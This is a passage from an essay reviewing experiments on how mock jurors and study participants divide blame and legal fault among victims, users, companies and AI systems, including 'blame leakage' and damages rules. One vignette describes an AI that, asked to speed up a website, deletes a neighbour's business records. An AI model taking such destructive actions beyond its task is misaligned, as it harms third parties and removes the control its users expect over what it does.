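*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) varied only how the machine was described. In one of its 24 stories, a factory machine drives a metal rod through a worker's shoulder. Some participants read about an "autonomous fabrication robot" and others about a "fabrication machine". Calling the machine a robot raised blame for it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but made no difference to blame for the manager responsible for safety.

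A further experiment described a military robot that had killed a girl. People blamed a sophisticated robot more than a simple one (3.5 against 3.0), but they blamed the commanding officer about 5.0 either way, and the operator almost as much. Earlier research on cars, including McManus and Rutchick's, had found that automation shifts blame from the driver to the manufacturer. Dawtry and Callan found no such shift from one person to another, and their participants blamed the machine in addition to the humans.

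### When jurors may not blame the AI

People who rate each party's blame separately can rate every party high, but a jury's percentages of fault have to add up to 100. An AI cannot be assigned a percentage, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay. In November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on what happens to the fault that jurors would otherwise have assigned to the AI.

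They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees and taught them a simplified version of negligence law. Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits, which produced 398 records. The victim had lost $100,000 in each:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice for fake kidnapping recordings, and a scammer used one of them to trick her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition ignored the warning on an AI-written diet plan, fasted on a friend's advice and ended up in hospital.
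- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, and strangers then extracted long passages.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

The victim sued the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. The experiment had three phases.

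1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. The researchers told them that the AI could not legally be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained how the percentages would affect compensation. Participants divided the fault a final time, with a calculator that displayed the resulting sums.

Of the 190 participants who passed both comprehension checks in the first phase, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They blamed it far more often in the cases of the novel and the deleted records, where the company's product had contributed to the harm, than in those of the kidnapping and the diet. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted records and the company none, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent but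 reasoned that it could only do what the company's settings allowed. People who thought of their everyday AI systems as more human-like were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

### Fifteen per cent to reassign

Three participants initially assigned the same shares of fault for the leaked novel: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, each handled its 15 per cent differently.

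One participant gave the whole 15 per cent to the company. Another kept the remaining parties' shares in the same proportions. Those shares totalled 85 per cent, so dividing each by 0.85 gives 12, 47 and 41 per cent after rounding. The last participant reduced the company's share and increased the other two parties' shares.

The differences matter because of how damages work. In many American states, the victim's own share reduces the compensation, and each defendant may owe only its own share of the rest. On that basis, the three answers would have these results:

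| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company owes | User owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| Same proportions as before | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $41,000 |
| Blame moves away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $45,000 |

If the editor has no money, the author recovers $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000, although all three participants had started with identical percentages.

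Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. They measured it in two ways. If the company should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). That figure includes people who merely kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions and may have had no opinion about who should answer for the AI. If only departures from those proportions count, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records (27 per cent). The second measure leaves out two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because no other party had a share to rescale.

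The lower figure is better evidence that people actively moved blame away from the company. But no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI available both times, so some changes may just have been people reconsidering their first answer. Other participants moved blame towards the company. One participant wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

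California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI could have the same weakness. It stops jurors from assigning a share of fault to the software, but it does not specify who should receive that share. If jurors behave like the participant in the last row, they may still assign part of it to the victim.

When blame shifts to the user, the result resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and its manufacturer. Uber's operator in Tempe is a partial example, since prosecutors charged her and not the company, but she had also neglected a clear duty. The users in the four lawsuits were also partly at fault. The editor knew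 that he should ask before uploading someone else's manuscript. Blaming him more may be fair, but it is hard to see why he should deserve more blame just because the AI is no longer on the list.

### Do jurors change the facts to change the payment?

Some American rules make a single percentage point very valuable. The third phase tested whether people adjust their findings once they know this. Each participant in the main groups learned one of four such rules:

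- Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all gets nothing.
- Under a 50 per cent bar, a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing.
- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full compensation, less the victim's own share, from any defendant with some fault.
- In a modified version of joint and several liability, that applies only to a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault.

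A comparison group learned only the ordinary rules, under which each percentage point costs the same.

Few people crossed a threshold. The result changed in 10 of 258 records in the main groups (3.9 per cent) and in 3 of 131 in the comparison group (2.3 per cent). Those who crossed one rarely admitted that money was the reason. One reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the compensation, and called it a "small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent after assuming, without support in the story, that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe.

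Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. Their evidence is fairly weak. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but the estimates were imprecise. The estimate for the 51 per cent rule was compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a rise of 15 percentage points in findings that favoured the victim. With all four rules combined, such findings rose by a statistically significant 3.9 points. The researchers also did not tell participants whether the users in the four lawsuits could pay, although some of the training examples included a user with no money. A juror who knew that the user could not pay would have more reason to find some fault with the company.

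The proposal would help the novelist whose book was leaked. Even in the last row of the table, he could collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000. But it would not change the blame that had shifted to him, or help a victim whose jury assigned the company no fault. In the first phase, the participant who assigned the AI 65 per cent of the blame for the deleted records had assigned the company none.

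### Do people blame the human or the machine more?

Edmond Awad and colleagues asked nearly 5,000 people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, people blamed the human more when both had failed to brake, regardless of which was supposed to be the main driver. Later research on a similar question by Awad, Matija Franklin and David Lagnado, from 2021, found the opposite. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

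The two projects made different comparisons. Awad's respondents judged a person and a machine in the same car, and may have thought that the person was there to catch the machine's mistakes. Franklin's respondents compared an automated car with another driven by a person, so nobody was supervising the machine. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a machine drives worse than it should and that a human supervisor should have stopped it.

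Blame also depends on whether one party has clearly done something wrong. When the backup driver in Awad's stories wrongly seized control and caused the crash, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found the same pattern in stories about driving, medicine and war. Its 628 participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

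*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a bank's loan team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or one person and an AI, and the stories did not reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants moved a slider to divide the responsibility between the two members.

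People consistently placed more responsibility on a human who had worked with an AI than on one who had worked with a colleague. In one experiment, observers gave the human about 65 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 51 when it was another employee. Participants did this even when they imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute much of the effect to participants thinking the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague. The effect was not explained by how much of a mind participants thought the AI had.

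In the first experiment, people who imagined working with an AI accepted more responsibility than those who imagined working with a colleague (48 points out of 100, compared with 41), but they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI. Participants could not use the slider to assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a developer a large role when the story mentioned one, and Nyilasy's participants might have done the same if they had been given the option.

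In Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the results depended on how people were asked to assign blame, even within one set of experiments. Joo made an AI seem more human by giving it a name and hobbies. In one story, an AI called "Tony", who likes to play the guitar, shows violent videos to a three-year-old. In all the experiments, people blamed a human-like AI more than a plain one. They blamed the company less when the shares of blame had to add up to 100 per cent, but not when they rated everyone separately, as in Dawtry and Callan's research.

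American jurors who apportion fault use percentages, so requiring blame to add up to a fixed total is closer to what they do, except that they cannot assign a share to the AI. The evidence that "Tony" reduces the company's blame is also weak, because the experiment that required percentages had only 101 participants and its results were barely significant. The company still received more blame than the AI.

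### Handing over the whole task

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used real money, whereas most vignettes measure opinions that have no financial consequences for the participant. They had 149 participants at a German university solve visual puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another person's payment. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm that the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

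The answers for a bad outcome were, on average:

| Substitute available | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

Delegating to an algorithm therefore earned a decision-maker about 44 cents more than failing personally, which was a statistically significant difference, while delegating to a person had no significant effect. All four averages are positive, so the "lower punishment" the researchers describe was a larger average reward. Decision-makers did not seem to exploit this leniency, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

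The two experiments used different baselines, so this result may not contradict that of Nyilasy and colleagues. A bank employee who works with an AI may look worse than one who shares the blame with a colleague but better than one who made the mistake alone. The findings would clearly conflict only if people also treated delegation to a machine more leniently than delegation to a person. The averages differ in that direction (€1.30 against €0.83), but Feier and colleagues do not report directly testing the difference.

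The tasks also differed in that the loan employee stayed involved and could perhaps have overruled the AI, while the puzzle-solver handed everything over. Keeping an officer in the process might therefore draw more blame to that officer, while automating the whole decision might leave less blame for anyone in particular. If this holds outside the laboratory, it would give agencies a bad incentive to remove the officer, who is supposed to be the safeguard.

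### Explanations, blame and payment

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that because errors in modern AI are harder to trace than bugs in older rule-based software, people are more likely to blame the visible system than the institution behind it. If so, the source of a rule could affect blame, and the public should find it easier to blame the officials behind a points table than those behind a learned score.

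In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) told some participants why an AI had made a harmful decision. Simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or its user. But when the AI gave race or gender as its reason, people blamed the developer and the user more, though not the AI. ChatGPT's explanations for the cancelled humanities grants might therefore have increased public blame for the officials who used them, as well as helping the plaintiffs in court.

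This is only a partial test of Killoran and Park's idea, because a short explanation from an AI is not the same as a rule that anyone can read. Lima and colleagues found that blame for the AI depended mostly on whether a person thought machines could be blamed at all. People who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the developer and the user. A jury could easily include some people who think machines can be blamed and others who don't.

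Who is to blame is also a separate question from who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues describe another 2023 study by Lima and several co-authors, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines but expected developers to pay more. Someone could reasonably think the editor behaved worse than the AI company but the company should cover most of the loss, because it has more money and can buy insurance. In 1944, Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court used the insurance argument to support strict product liability in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle.

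Jurors who divide fault in percentages can't easily express that view, because the same number represents both how badly a defendant behaved and how much it owes. The Key Largo jury could also set a separate amount for punitive damages.

### What vignettes can tell a court

Iyad Rahwan, who worked with Awad on the car experiments, thought their results suggested that the public, and perhaps courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmaker. He suggested that stricter safety regulation might be needed to compensate. The driver's two-thirds share of the blame in the Key Largo case fits his prediction, but the punitive damages against Tesla don't. A single verdict can't settle the matter, and the jury heard evidence that a story about two drivers who failed to brake leaves out. It heard about Tesla's marketing, the repeated warnings the driver had received and the company's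 alleged deletion of data.

Vignettes also remove the uncertainty that makes many AI cases difficult, because they state facts that the parties in a real case would dispute. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had done, whereas the claimants' experts in Key Largo had trouble explaining why the car had not braked. Nguyen and colleagues even provided one-line answers about who could have prevented the harm. Participants used such facts sensibly. When two parties had both contributed to the harm but one had more of a duty or ability to prevent it, participants assigned that party at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 58 per cent expected if the shares had been shuffled at random.

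Real jurors also hear lawyers on both sides and then discuss the case with one another. Nguyen's participants worked alone and online, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Discussion might reduce many of the remaining disagreements, or a confident juror might persuade the others that the AI acted alone.

Vignettes are more useful for testing what a court can control. For example, a judge could tell jurors to treat whatever the AI did as the company's own act. Researchers could give that instruction to half of a group of mock jurors and see whether that half assigns less blame to the victim. They could test different verdict forms the same way. Because jurors are assigned to versions at random, such an experiment can show that the wording caused the difference, even if it can't predict the percentages of blame in a real trial.

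The results apply less directly to judges who sit without a jury, as in Munich, Singapore and the humanities grants case. These judges must give reasons and apply legal tests, and Killoran and Park note that courts ask "which human actors made which decisions under what obligations". Intuition can still affect their rulings because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal causation often relies on common sense. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily treated the developer as a cause once they knew it had skipped its security tests, but a claimant in a real case would first have to obtain the test records.
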